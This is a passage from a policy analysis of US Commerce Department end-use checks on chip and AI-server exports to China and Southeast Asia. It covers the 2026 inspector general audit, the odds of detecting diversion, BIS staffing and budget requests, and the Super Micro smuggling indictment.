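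China's strict Covid controls coincided with the halt and may help to explain it, but their easing cannot explain why the checks resumed when they did. China kept most of those controls until December 7, 2022, and quarantined arriving travelers until January 2023. By December 16, BIS had already completed enough checks to clear 26 parties.

Nine Russian parties were also on the Unverified List, and BIS moved all nine to the Entity List on December 16 after their government did not allow timely checks (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List*, 2022). This showed China that BIS would carry out its threat. But the policy works on countries whose companies still expect to buy American goods, and Russian companies had already lost most legal access to American technology and had little left to protect.

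The sweeping chip controls that BIS issued on the same day as the policy may also have helped, because they gave MOFCOM little reason to doubt that Washington was willing to hurt Chinese companies. The effects of the two actions cannot be separated.

Beijing credits cooperation for the August 2023 removals from the Unverified List. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson said they showed that the two countries could address specific concerns "through communication based on mutual respect", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *China Applauds US Decision to Drop Companies From Unverified List* (2023). MOFCOM attributed them to the joint efforts of both sides, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and the spokesperson added that China would keep defending its companies' legitimate rights and interests. In this account, China cooperates as an equal and expects removals in return, without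 accepting that the United States has a right to inspect.

The two accounts can be reconciled. MOFCOM could have responded to a threat and still preferred to call the result cooperation, especially since BIS did reward that cooperation by delisting companies. Diplomacy may also have influenced the timing of the August removals, which came days before Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo visited China. Yang and Lin call them an olive branch in *China welcomes US removal of 27 Chinese entities from Unverified List*. But diplomacy could explain only when BIS announced the removals, since BIS had already reported more than 90 completed visits by then.

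During Raimondo's trip, the two governments set up a group to exchange information about export control enforcement, with Axelrod leading the American side. It first met on August 29, 2023. Raimondo said afterwards that American officials were "clear about how we expect end-use checks to happen", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Officials Talk Export Enforcement, End-Use Checks With China*. She refused China's request to lift restrictions on some advanced technologies, and said China had made no concrete promises on the trip. The exchange gave officials somewhere to raise delayed visits, but it did not commit MOFCOM to a faster schedule.

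### From more visits to caught diversion

Axelrod told the senators that the new checks had let BIS verify that controlled items went where they were supposed to go. This is a much stronger claim than saying that China was letting officers in. Whether it holds depends on how likely an officer was to notice if the goods had gone somewhere else.

Conditions in late 2022 made it hard to catch violators. BIS had publicly named the companies, so they knew officers wanted to visit. A company listed since February had at least eight months' warning. The policy also did not change the terms of the 2004 understanding. A visit on the last day of the first 60-day period would still be on time, which would give a company like Lakeside ample time to borrow back missing servers.

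Suppose that BIS had picked 130 Chinese buyers at random and that every check had ended favorably. If a visit always exposed diversion, BIS could be 95 percent confident that no more than about 2 percent of buyers were diverting goods. But if a well-prepared company could fool the officer four times out of five, BIS could be equally confident only that no more than about 11 percent were. To choose between these estimates, BIS would need to know how often its officers miss diversion, which it could not learn by making more visits of the same kind.

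The real checks were not a random sample either. BIS preferred to check risky buyers, which would make a good record more reassuring, but MOFCOM influenced the schedule, which would make it less reassuring.

The visits were still useful. They cleared dozens of companies, which made it easier for American exporters to trade with them, and companies with something to hide now had to risk a visit. But even Axelrod (2024), who had strong reason to defend the policy, said in *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks* that BIS could not succeed "by end-use checks and investigations alone". BIS had about 150 agents and 40 analysts to deal with more than 32 million dual-use exports a year.

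### The threat after the trade truce

Axelrod and Kurland's counts end in January 2024, so they are a poor guide to how MOFCOM treats requests now. The inspector general's 2026 audit has yearly totals. BIS kept using the Unverified List, adding three more Chinese parties in October 2024 (*Revisions to the Unverified List*, 2024).

The greater uncertainty is whether MOFCOM still believes that a refused visit would put a Chinese company on the Entity List. Hull pointed out in 2023 that a listed company could escape the restrictions by changing its name or address. In September 2025 BIS partly addressed this by extending the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Then, under a trade truce with China, the United States suspended that rule for a year from November 10, 2025, while China suspended new controls on rare earth exports. The truce could affect end-use checks even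 without mentioning them, because it showed Beijing that the reach of the Entity List was negotiable and gave American officials a reason to avoid new listings that might upset the deal.

China can also retaliate in kind. In June 2026 MOFCOM put ten American entities on its own export control list, which bars sales of Chinese dual-use goods to them (Hsiao, 2026, *China places 10 US entities on export control list, restricts dual-use exports*). If BIS now listed a Chinese company over a missed visit, it would have to consider which American company China might target in response.

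Washington still considers penalizing companies as a way to influence governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule issued in November, warned that countries that tolerate evasion of the new controls could face import restrictions and further license requirements, and that foreign parties involved could go on the Entity List. But such warnings are effective only if the Commerce Department is willing to act on them. Former Commerce officials allege that it failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. If they are right, MOFCOM has less to fear from a missed deadline than it did in 2022.

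Even full access would not have addressed Congress's latest complaint. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said in November 2026 that Nvidia had sold at least 879,000 AI chips, with Commerce's approval, to companies linked to the Chinese military (Appel, 2026, *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales*). An officer could visit such a company, find a real business with every chip in place, and correctly report that the goods had reached the approved buyer.

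## The 2026 audit of checks on exports to China and Hong Kong

Yearly figures on checks in China and Hong Kong come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, which published its audit on military-civil fusion on June 23, 2026. The auditors reviewed all 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS had approved for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024 (October 2019 to September 2024) to see whether BIS had made the checks on time and acted against companies with poor results. BIS had left 99 of the 642 open.

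The auditors worked from BIS's case database, its written procedures and interviews with staff. The procedures included a June 2011 guide to conducting checks, which is more than eleven years older than the chip controls. The audit is good evidence of how BIS manages its checks, but the auditors don't report visiting any buyers, so it shows little about how well an officer can spot diversion on site. The auditors left out pre-license checks. They also left out how BIS chooses which shipments to check, because their office had covered that seven weeks earlier in its audit on Russia and Belarus.

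| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Verifications approved | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | about 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | about 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | about 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | about 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | about 10,300 |

BIS approved almost four times as many verifications in 2023 as in 2022, which fits what officials said about the effect of the 60-day policy. BIS's approvals fell by 27 percent in 2024 but were still about twice what they had been in 2020 and 2021. The audit's figures end in September 2024.

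### Ninety-nine open files

Officers had never conducted 23 of the 99 open checks. The goods in those 23 checks were worth $1.75 million in total, and the auditors blacked out descriptions of the goods at BIS's request. That sum would buy only a handful of eight-chip AI servers, so the goods cannot have included a shipment the size of Lakeside's, though they may have included a few chips. Four of the checks concerned goods worth less than $10,000 each.

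The auditors blamed weak supervision at BIS for the missed visits and did not mention any Chinese refusal. They recommended, among other things, that supervisors check that analysts have told the export control officers which checks to make. This suggests that analysts never sent some of the 23 requests to the officers. When the auditors pointed out the missed visits, BIS put internal notices on the buyers so that they would face more scrutiny before receiving further American goods. BIS could probably do little else about buyers in mainland China, since the 2004 understanding reportedly gives it only 180 days from shipment to ask for a visit.

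The other 76 checks were late. Most had taken place, but the analyst had not rated the result and sent it to a supervisor. BIS gives analysts ten days to do this after a favorable visit and five days after an unfavorable or unverified one. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and two for more than four years.

A check has little effect until analysts act on its result, and the audit found that they sometimes failed to do so. In five cases, they did not open an investigative lead when they should have. In 13 cases, they did not add Chinese parties with unfavorable or unverified results to the internal watch list. A company left off the list could apply for another license without the extra screening that its result should have triggered. The auditors did not report whether any of the 13 did so, and they did not identify any goods that were diverted as a result. After the auditors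 raised the 13 cases, BIS added the companies to the list, opened leads, or did both.

These thirteen cases mean that at least 17 percent of the late files contained a bad result. That is the audit's only hint about how Chinese companies perform. The auditors had access to the ratings but published no breakdown, so there is no public figure for how many companies passed.

Managers learned about the 99 open checks from the auditors because BIS's database cannot alert anyone that a check is overdue. Supervisors have to open the records one by one to find out, and BIS had no procedure to make sure that they did. BIS plans to overhaul its computer systems rather than add alerts to the database.

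The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General had already warned BIS in a 2020 audit that some checks had stayed open for years because no supervisor had given them a final rating. BIS agreed to write standard procedures. During its Russia and Belarus audit, the office reviewed the resulting guides and found that they explained only how to enter data.

### BIS's objection

BIS accepted both recommendations in the China audit, which were that supervisors follow each check from approval to closure and that the head of export enforcement get regular reports. But it objected to the main finding, that its enforcement of the controls on China and Hong Kong had been inadequate. BIS said the auditors had examined only one part of its enforcement work, and that the current administration was already repairing weaknesses left by the previous one. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General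 agreed that checks are only one part but kept the finding, saying that end-use checks are BIS's primary means of verifying that buyers have not diverted goods and are using them as intended.

BIS's objection to the wording is reasonable, because its handling of 642 checks cannot show how well all its work on China performs. Kessler (2026), the under secretary in charge of the bureau, presented some of the other evidence to a House committee in July in *FY27 BIS Budget*. BIS imposed $16 million in penalties in 2024 and $324 million in 2025. In one case, Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking tools, agreed to a $252 million settlement over the illegal transshipment of its equipment.

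However, fines of this kind fall mainly on companies that American law can reach. They give exporters a strong reason to be careful about their customers, but BIS cannot learn from them whether a particular server is still in the building where the buyer promised to keep it. BIS needs visits, tips or intelligence to find that out, and the auditors had shown that it was misplacing the results of some of its visits.

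### Why the table understates coverage

In 2024 BIS approved checks for 0.0097 percent of exports to China and Hong Kong. The share is so low partly because the auditors counted all exports, most of which need no license. BIS had objected to the same kind of comparison in its reply to the Russia and Belarus audit, saying that most American exports fall outside its authority and that many others, such as farm products, do not justify a visit. The auditors answered that BIS still needed a better way to find the risky shipments.

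Both statements are true, but BIS is right that the percentage is a bad measure of coverage. The House committee's figures of 55 checks a year and roughly 4,000 active licenses give a rate of about 1.4 percent, more than a hundred times higher than that percentage. This rate is flawed too, because BIS also checks goods that exporters shipped without a license.

The count of exports also gives every shipment the same weight, whether it is one spare valve or a load of AI servers. The table therefore doesn't show whether BIS visited the buyers of a large share of the licensed AI chips in China or of none of them.

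### How 146 checks fit into a two-year halt

The table seems to contradict Kurland's statement that China had allowed no checks for over two years before October 2022, but there are good reasons to think both are accurate. BIS approved 146 post-shipment verifications in fiscal years 2021 and 2022, which fall entirely within that period. The auditors did not discuss the halt.

Many of the 146 checks were probably in Hong Kong. US export regulations treat Hong Kong as part of China, and the auditors did not count the two separately. BIS has its own officer in Hong Kong, and the authorities there had not restricted visits in the past, so BIS could have kept checking companies there while MOFCOM ignored its requests for checks on the mainland.

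The auditors also counted checks by the date BIS approved them. If BIS approved a visit to Shanghai in March 2022, the check counts toward fiscal year 2022 even if MOFCOM did not schedule it until December, which falls in fiscal year 2023. Some mainland checks approved during the halt must have been delayed like this, because BIS had a backlog when visits resumed.

BIS may have closed other mainland checks without a visit, since it could rate a check as unverified if MOFCOM refused the visit. This would help explain why the auditors listed only 23 checks as never conducted, despite a halt of more than two years.

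The same reasoning applies to the 238 checks approved in fiscal year 2023, which almost exactly matches the first year of the 60-day policy. Kurland reported slightly more than 130 completed checks in China for that year. If Kurland meant the mainland, roughly 100 of the 238 approved checks were either in Hong Kong or not yet done when the year ended. The difference would be larger if some of Kurland's 130 were pre-license checks, which the auditors did not count. Using 238 as the number of times officers inspected goods in mainland China that year may therefore nearly double the true figure. BIS could clear this up by publishing separate totals for the mainland and Hong Kong, with the dates of the visits.

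### The odds of a visit

Even with these corrections, the table is useful for working out how much BIS could learn from choosing its checks at random. Suppose a company diverted 100 shipments in fiscal year 2024, and BIS picked its 174 checks by lottery from all 1,786,369 exports. The chance that any one shipment came up was about 0.0000974. The chance that at least one of the 100 came up was:

1 − (1 − 0.0000974)^100 ≈ 0.0097

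So the company had about a 1 percent chance that an officer would ask about any of its diverted shipments. To raise this to 50 percent, BIS would need to make about 12,300 checks a year in China and Hong Kong. In fiscal year 2024 its officers made just over 1,400 checks worldwide, according to a proposed amendment in the U.S. House (2026). No plausible budget would pay for enough random checks, and an officer who did check a diverted shipment might not notice the diversion.

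BIS does not use a lottery. Its analysts look for suspicious shipments, and this can change the result completely. If they can narrow the 1.79 million exports down to a smaller pool and then choose 174 from it at random, the chance of checking a diverted shipment depends on the size of the pool and on how many diverted shipments are in it:

| Pool of exports | Diverted shipments in the pool | Chance of checking at least one |
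|---|---|---|
| All 1,786,369 | 100 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 100 | 29% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 97% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 30% |

If the pool of 5,000 contains all 100 diverted shipments, the company would almost certainly get a visit. The last row covers a smuggler who has learned to make most shipments look ordinary. The table assumes that analysts draw at random from the pool. In practice they rank shipments and pick from the top, so they would do better than the table shows if their ranking is good and worse if it is bad.

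These numbers also understate how easy it is to find a company that buys often, because analysts look at companies as well as single shipments, and an officer who visits about one order can ask about the others. BIS has far fewer chances to find a buyer who takes one large delivery and then disappears.

### Twenty-nine serial numbers

An officer who has reached the right building needs to check only a small sample to detect a substantial shortfall. If 10 percent of the equipment is missing, an officer who picks 29 serial numbers at random from the exporter's list and asks to see each item has about a 95 percent chance of picking at least one missing item. The chance that all 29 are present is 0.9^29, or just under 5 percent. These odds are nearly the same whether the buyer received 1,000 chips or 100,000.

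Detecting a smaller shortfall requires checking more chips. If Lakeside had sold only ten of its 1,000 chips, the officer would need to check about 260 to be equally confident.

The sample also has to be random, which is inconvenient in a data center. With eight chips to a server, 29 randomly chosen chips would be spread over more than 20 machines. An officer short of time might prefer to open four servers and read the numbers on all 32 chips inside. But if Lakeside has been selling whole servers, those 32 chips count as only four independent draws, and the chance of discovering a 10 percent shortfall falls to about one in three.

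The calculation also assumes that the serial numbers are genuine. Prosecutors' allegations of faked serial numbers in a case in Southeast Asia give reason to doubt this.

The officer also needs the list of numbers, and BIS has kept poor records of some past checks. In the Russia and Belarus audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed the files of 157 checks. For 111 of them, the database lacked shipping records or other documents, or the evidence that the officer had collected on site. Analysts later produced additional documents for 79 of the 111, but for seven they could find nothing, not even the officer's trip report. The auditors had selected every unfavorable and unverified result but only 25 favorable ones, so the 157 checks were not typical.

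Even so, supervisors were giving final ratings based on the officer's summary, sometimes without the supporting photographs, emails and shipping documents. Without those records, a supervisor cannot tell whether a favorable rating is based on 29 serial numbers or three.

### How analysts choose

The most worrying part of the Russia and Belarus audit may be its account of how analysts work, because the odds depend so heavily on selection. Eight analysts were responsible for choosing these checks. Most did not indicate that they used the priorities BIS issues each year, and one was not familiar with them. Some looked up whether the companies in a transaction had past violations, while others did not mention doing this consistently. None of the eight carried out a risk assessment for their region.

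They also kept no record of the analysis behind their choices, which makes it hard for BIS to learn from its results. If a check exposes a front company, knowing which warning sign led the analyst there would help BIS look for the same sign elsewhere.

Some new analysts lacked the clearance to search certain export databases and worked from spreadsheets that more experienced colleagues had prepared. A senior BIS official compared the exercise to finding a needle in a haystack.

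This account of BIS's selection methods comes from the auditors' study of checks related to Russia and Belarus, but they referred readers of the China audit to it. There is no sign that analysts choose Chinese shipments differently.

BIS's main evidence that its analysts choose well which exports to check is the share of checks with bad results. That share was almost 20 percent for Russia and Belarus. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report on BIS's enforcement of semiconductor controls by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives a figure of about 25 percent for all countries. If front companies and diverted shipments are rare among exports in general, checks chosen at random would find problems much less often than one time in four.

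But nobody knows what choosing companies at random would achieve. To find out, BIS would have to choose some that way and compare the results with those of its other visits. Even 20 or 30 random visits a year would give it a rough baseline over time, though they would leave fewer visits for companies it already suspects. Without a baseline, BIS "has no real ability to measure" how much the checks strengthen compliance, according to the auditors.

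The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, saying that the number depends on changing priorities and on whether officers can get access, and that an arbitrary target would make staff rush visits to meet it. The office replied that BIS already sets targets for end-use checks in its annual performance plan.

BIS's worry about quotas is reasonable, because an officer who had to make 200 visits a year would be tempted to fill the total with short visits to cooperative companies in Hong Kong. But the auditors had asked for an assessment, which BIS could make without setting a quota. If its analysts can narrow the field to 5,000 shipments, 174 checks may be plenty, but if they can't get below 50,000, BIS needs either several times as many checks or better analysis.

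### Too few officers, or too little access

For its 2024 report, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations questioned BIS officials and had them demonstrate their computer systems. At the time, BIS had 11 export control officers in nine places, including mainland China and Hong Kong, and one analyst in Canada. Pairs of agents visited countries outside the officers' regions and could make 25 to 30 checks in a week. But these trips had no budget line of their own, and a team might visit a given country only every two or three years. BIS officials said they would make significantly more checks if they could hire more officers. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* adds that one officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia.

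The subcommittee cited Armenia and Georgia as an example of how this affects coverage. Four American chip companies exported nearly 12 times as much to Armenia in 2023 as in 2021, the year before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Public reports had identified companies in Armenia and Georgia that were helping Russia get chips. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS made five checks in Armenia related to Russian diversion and none in Georgia. By 2024 BIS had an officer in neighboring Turkey, but the subcommittee concluded that limited resources were holding down the number of checks.

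Staffing is probably not the tightest limit on checks in China. According to Kurland's testimony, BIS had two officers in Beijing and one in Hong Kong. If those three had made all 174 of the verifications that BIS approved in fiscal year 2024, they would have averaged 58 each. The worldwide average was 127, based on 1,400 checks and 11 officers. The comparison is rough, because the 174 exclude pre-license checks and visiting teams made some of the 1,400. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that officers in China could make more visits if the Chinese authorities let them. BIS itself named access as one factor in how many checks it can make.

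Language may matter too, because an officer who doesn't read Chinese can read a serial number but not Lakeside's customer contracts. A former BIS official had told the House Foreign Affairs Committee's majority staff that the bureau had one employee proficient in Mandarin while the official worked there.

### Computers from 2006

The Senate investigators found that BIS's core computer systems dated from 2006 and had received only patches since then. The system that licensing officers use can search for only one company at a time, and some fields need an exact match, so a search for "Inc." can miss a company listed as "Incorporated". This must be a particular problem with Chinese companies, whose names can often be written in English in several ways.

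The end-use check database has similar problems. Staff cannot search the text inside a document, upload several files at once, or store an Excel spreadsheet. An analyst who wants to know whether an officer has already seen a particular serial number would have to open the old reports one at a time.

In 2022 BIS staff told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, that they spent about 80 percent of their time looking for data and 20 percent analyzing it, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. BIS estimated that modern systems would cost $25 million a year for four years. In June 2026 Representative Crow (2026), a Colorado Democrat, proposed in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33* that BIS replace its main systems and keep modernizing through fiscal year 2030, if Congress provided the money.

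### The $450 million request

When the subcommittee reported in December 2024, BIS's budget was $191 million. Adjusted for inflation, its funding for core export control work had hardly changed since 2010, while its licensing workload had grown from about 20,000 licenses a year in 2012 to more than 40,000 in 2023.

Kessler asked Congress in June 2025 for $303 million for fiscal year 2026. Part of the money would have raised the number of export control officers abroad from 12 to 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). Congress provided $235 million, the figure in the Senate Appropriations Committee Majority's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights*.

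By July 2026, Kessler was saying that BIS had 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas. BIS may have roughly doubled its presence abroad in about a year. The figure may instead include funded positions that were still empty, since Congress had recently given BIS extra money to hire export control officers. If so, fewer than 25 officials were available to conduct checks.

For fiscal year 2027, BIS asked for $450 million, nearly double its 2026 budget, and 1,077 positions. The enforcement unit would grow from 299 positions to 669, and its budget from $122 million to $301 million. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027* lists 290 more agents in the United States, 40 more export control officers abroad, 57 positions to generate leads and prosecute cases, and 38 specialized engineers. Kessler told the House committee that enforcement staff had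 more cases and leads than they could handle. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee in April that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026).

Congress has been sympathetic to funding BIS but slow to act. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee voted 32 to 28 to approve its spending bill for Commerce and several other agencies (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The bill included the full $450 million for BIS, according to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of November 12, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), included $414 million, of which BIS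 could keep $94 million until it was spent. That $94 million would suit a computer project that takes several years, although the draft does not reserve it for one.

Neither bill had become law by December 8, more than two months into the fiscal year, and the government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on December 11. That day, House Appropriations Committee chair Cole (2026) proposed extending the stopgap to March 19, 2027, in *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*. The package included only two full-year spending bills, one for Congress and one for military construction and veterans, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026). Stopgap laws generally hold agencies near the previous year's level, so BIS probably still had a budget close to $235 million.

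If the full request becomes law, the 40 additional officers should make a large difference in places like Southeast Asia, where one person has covered a whole region. They would help less in mainland China, where MOFCOM controls access.

For China, the money for analysts and computers looks more valuable. In the example of 50,000 suspicious shipments, doubling the number of checks from 174 to 348 raises the chance of reaching the diverting company from 29 percent to 50 percent. Halving the pool to 25,000 without losing any of the diverted shipments has the same effect, and BIS can do that without asking Beijing. Better selection would not shorten the weeks of notice that a Chinese company may get before an officer arrives.

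## The Super Micro indictment and inspections outside China

A chip smuggled into China has no declared Chinese user for BIS to visit. On paper it belongs to a company in a third country, so any post-shipment verification takes place at that company's premises. Officers have some advantages there, because MOFCOM has no say in the visit and BIS can ask about shipments up to five years old. But the goods may already be in China, and the company may exist to hide that. The most detailed public account of such a visit comes from a criminal case in New York over servers made by Super Micro Computer, a California manufacturer.

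### The orders from "Company-1"

On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors unsealed an indictment of three people. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of Super Micro. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". Sun has since pleaded guilty, but the charges against the other two are unproven. Super Micro is not a defendant.

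According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them through its Taiwan facilities to Company-1, which allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. The case concerns servers with Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips, and nobody involved had a license to send them to China.

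Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. They have given no such figure for the rest of the period, so the total value of the servers that reached China may be less than $2.5 billion.

Prosecutors did not publish a count of the servers either. At a rough price of $350,000 for a server with eight chips, $510 million would buy about 1,460 servers holding 11,700 chips, and $2.5 billion would buy about 7,100 servers holding 57,000. An FBI official spoke of "hundreds of servers". If the $510 million alone bought only hundreds, each server would have cost more than half a million dollars, which is possible for the newest models.

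Even the lower figure is large compared with the $1.5 billion of licensed exports to China in 2021. Company-1 was spending almost that much each year on servers from one manufacturer. The *FY2025 BIS Annual Report* calls this the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever.

Other cases suggest that the total is larger. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that American policymakers are also looking at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. Adding these sums would not give a reliable total, because the Megaspeed figure covers the full value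 of the deals, the cases may overlap, and prosecutors can count only the smuggling they discover.

### Two inspections

Super Micro's compliance staff had doubts about Company-1 before the Commerce Department visited. As the orders grew, they put shipments on hold and began audits, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data center space for everything it was buying.

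In August 2025 Super Micro audited a warehouse that Company-1 rented. Prosecutors allege that the equipment on display included non-working replicas of Super Micro's servers, and that the conspirators used thousands of these replicas in all to deceive the company's compliance team. According to a report on the indictment by the California television station KEYT, one auditor was elsewhere, enjoying entertainment at Company-1's expense, and received photographs and videos from Sun instead of seeing the replicas in person.

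That December, a Commerce Department officer came to conduct a post-shipment verification. Prosecutors say Sun and another broker had prepared some of the same replicas for the visit, with labels and serial number stickers, and that surveillance cameras recorded them doing it. Sun then allegedly made false statements to the officer about servers that were already in China, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

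Super Micro says it was a victim too. A week after the arrests, its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote to stakeholders that the company was "deeply saddened and shocked" and that the alleged conduct broke its policies. The company cut ties with all three men, Liaw left the board, and the independent directors opened an investigation. In August 2026, the company said its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme and that it was working with investigators. If the allegations are true, the staff responsible for catching diversion had identified the right customer, and a member of the company's board helped restart the shipments.

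### The prosecution by late 2026

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, under a deal with prosecutors, and is due to be sentenced in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang is a fugitive. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the trial, originally set for November, will now start in March 2027 because Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defense.

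On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen and fugitive, to the case in a new indictment. They allege that Shao used his companies as a front for server orders that were really for Megaspeed and for customers in China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). Some of Megaspeed's customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military. The department says one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

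If this is right, the people who wanted the servers were at least two steps removed from the buyer named on the order. An officer who visited that buyer would have had to discover Shao's role, and then Shao's connection to Megaspeed or a customer in China.

### What part the check played

In their March announcements, prosecutors described the replicas as part of "an attempt to pass" the inspection but did not say whether the officer believed what Sun had prepared. BIS does not normally publish the ratings of individual checks.

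They also did not say how the government discovered the scheme. In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, the chief prosecutor in Manhattan praised that office, the FBI and the Commerce Department for "identifying, charging, and stopping" the scheme but did not mention the check. An FBI official credited the FBI's own investigation.

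The check probably did not uncover the scheme. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on December 8, 2026, that the departments had been investigating "for over a year", which puts the start before December 8, 2025. The check took place on an unspecified day that month. A grand jury returned the indictment on March 17, 2026, about three months later, which would be quick for a case involving encrypted messages and warehouses abroad if investigators had started from nothing. Most likely, somebody in the government already suspected Company-1 when the officer arrived. The check may have been part of the investigation, or BIS may have arranged it separately.

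The December check could still have helped the prosecution. A company that has sold its servers and hears that an inspector is coming must either explain where they went or lie about it, and a lie to a federal officer is useful evidence. There is video of Sun at work on the preparations for this visit. Prosecutors charged Sun with three conspiracies in March, and by October they had added a fourth count concerning obstruction of justice. News reports of the plea do not connect that count to the December check, but such a charge can cover false statements to an inspector.

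This benefit depended on investigators having other evidence. Without the video and the FBI inquiry, an officer who was fooled would have recommended a favorable rating. A check that fails this way is worse than no check, because it gives officials a reason to review the next order less carefully.

The December 2025 check also came late. The servers in the $510 million allegation had left about seven months earlier, and prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023. Even a perfect inspection could have stopped only future orders. If Company-1 had been in mainland China, the reported terms of the 2004 understanding would have given BIS until about mid-November to request a check on the earlier shipments.

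### Labels and working machines

Checking a random sample of serial numbers works only if the genuine numbers are attached to genuine servers. If the labels are on replicas, the officer will find every number on the list, whether the sample is 29 or 2,900. Counting boxes wouldn't detect the replicas either.

A larger sample does not help, but a better test does. Prosecutors describe the replicas as non-working, so an officer could have exposed one by asking to see it run. If half the servers in a warehouse were replicas, and the officer chose five at random to switch on, the chance of picking at least one replica would be:

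1 − 0.5^5 ≈ 97%

If nearly all of the servers were replicas, testing one would probably be enough to find out. Testing is easier in a data center than in a warehouse, where boxed servers have no suitable power supply or cooling. The officer might need an engineer and somewhere to connect the machine, but testing five servers in a morning would be more useful than reading labels for a week. Proposals for chips that report their own location are meant to address the same problem without a visit.

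The warehouse itself should have raised questions. AI servers are expensive and lose value quickly, so a company that has bought them for its own use wants them running. At about 10 kilowatts each, 7,100 servers would need about 71 megawatts, not counting cooling. An officer could ask where that power was coming from, then ask the electricity company or the landlord the same question. Company-1 would have less control over their answers than over its own leases, which prosecutors say were false.

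The allegations also make advance notice look more damaging, because a buyer with replicas does not need to borrow back the servers it has sold. BIS usually arranges visits in advance outside China too, and prosecutors say Sun prepared the warehouse before the inspection, so the buyer's side evidently knew about it. BIS would need to give shorter notice in Southeast Asia as well as in China, or use a test that buyers cannot defeat even with weeks to prepare.

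The alleged deception required thousands of replicas, rented space, and several people who could later talk to prosecutors. That is somewhat reassuring for BIS, because a small smuggler might not manage it. But the conspirators in this case allegedly had billions of dollars in sales to protect, and by December they already had replicas left over from the August audit.

### Licenses for five more countries

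Until November 2026, a company in Malaysia or Singapore could generally buy advanced AI chips without a BIS license, unless it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. For most of these sales, BIS therefore had no application to review, no license conditions to enforce and no occasion for a pre-license check.

On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The secretary of commerce can add other countries after consulting the State Department or the White House. The new rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS never enforced.

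This should make end-use checks in these countries more useful, mainly because officials can now do them before the chips ship. Prosecutors place Company-1 in Southeast Asia without naming the country. If it was in one of the four on the list, a similar buyer would now have to apply for a license. Officials could ask where it planned to install 7,100 servers, and an officer could inspect the building. If the building doesn't exist, BIS can refuse the sale, and inspectors won't have to distinguish real servers from replicas later.

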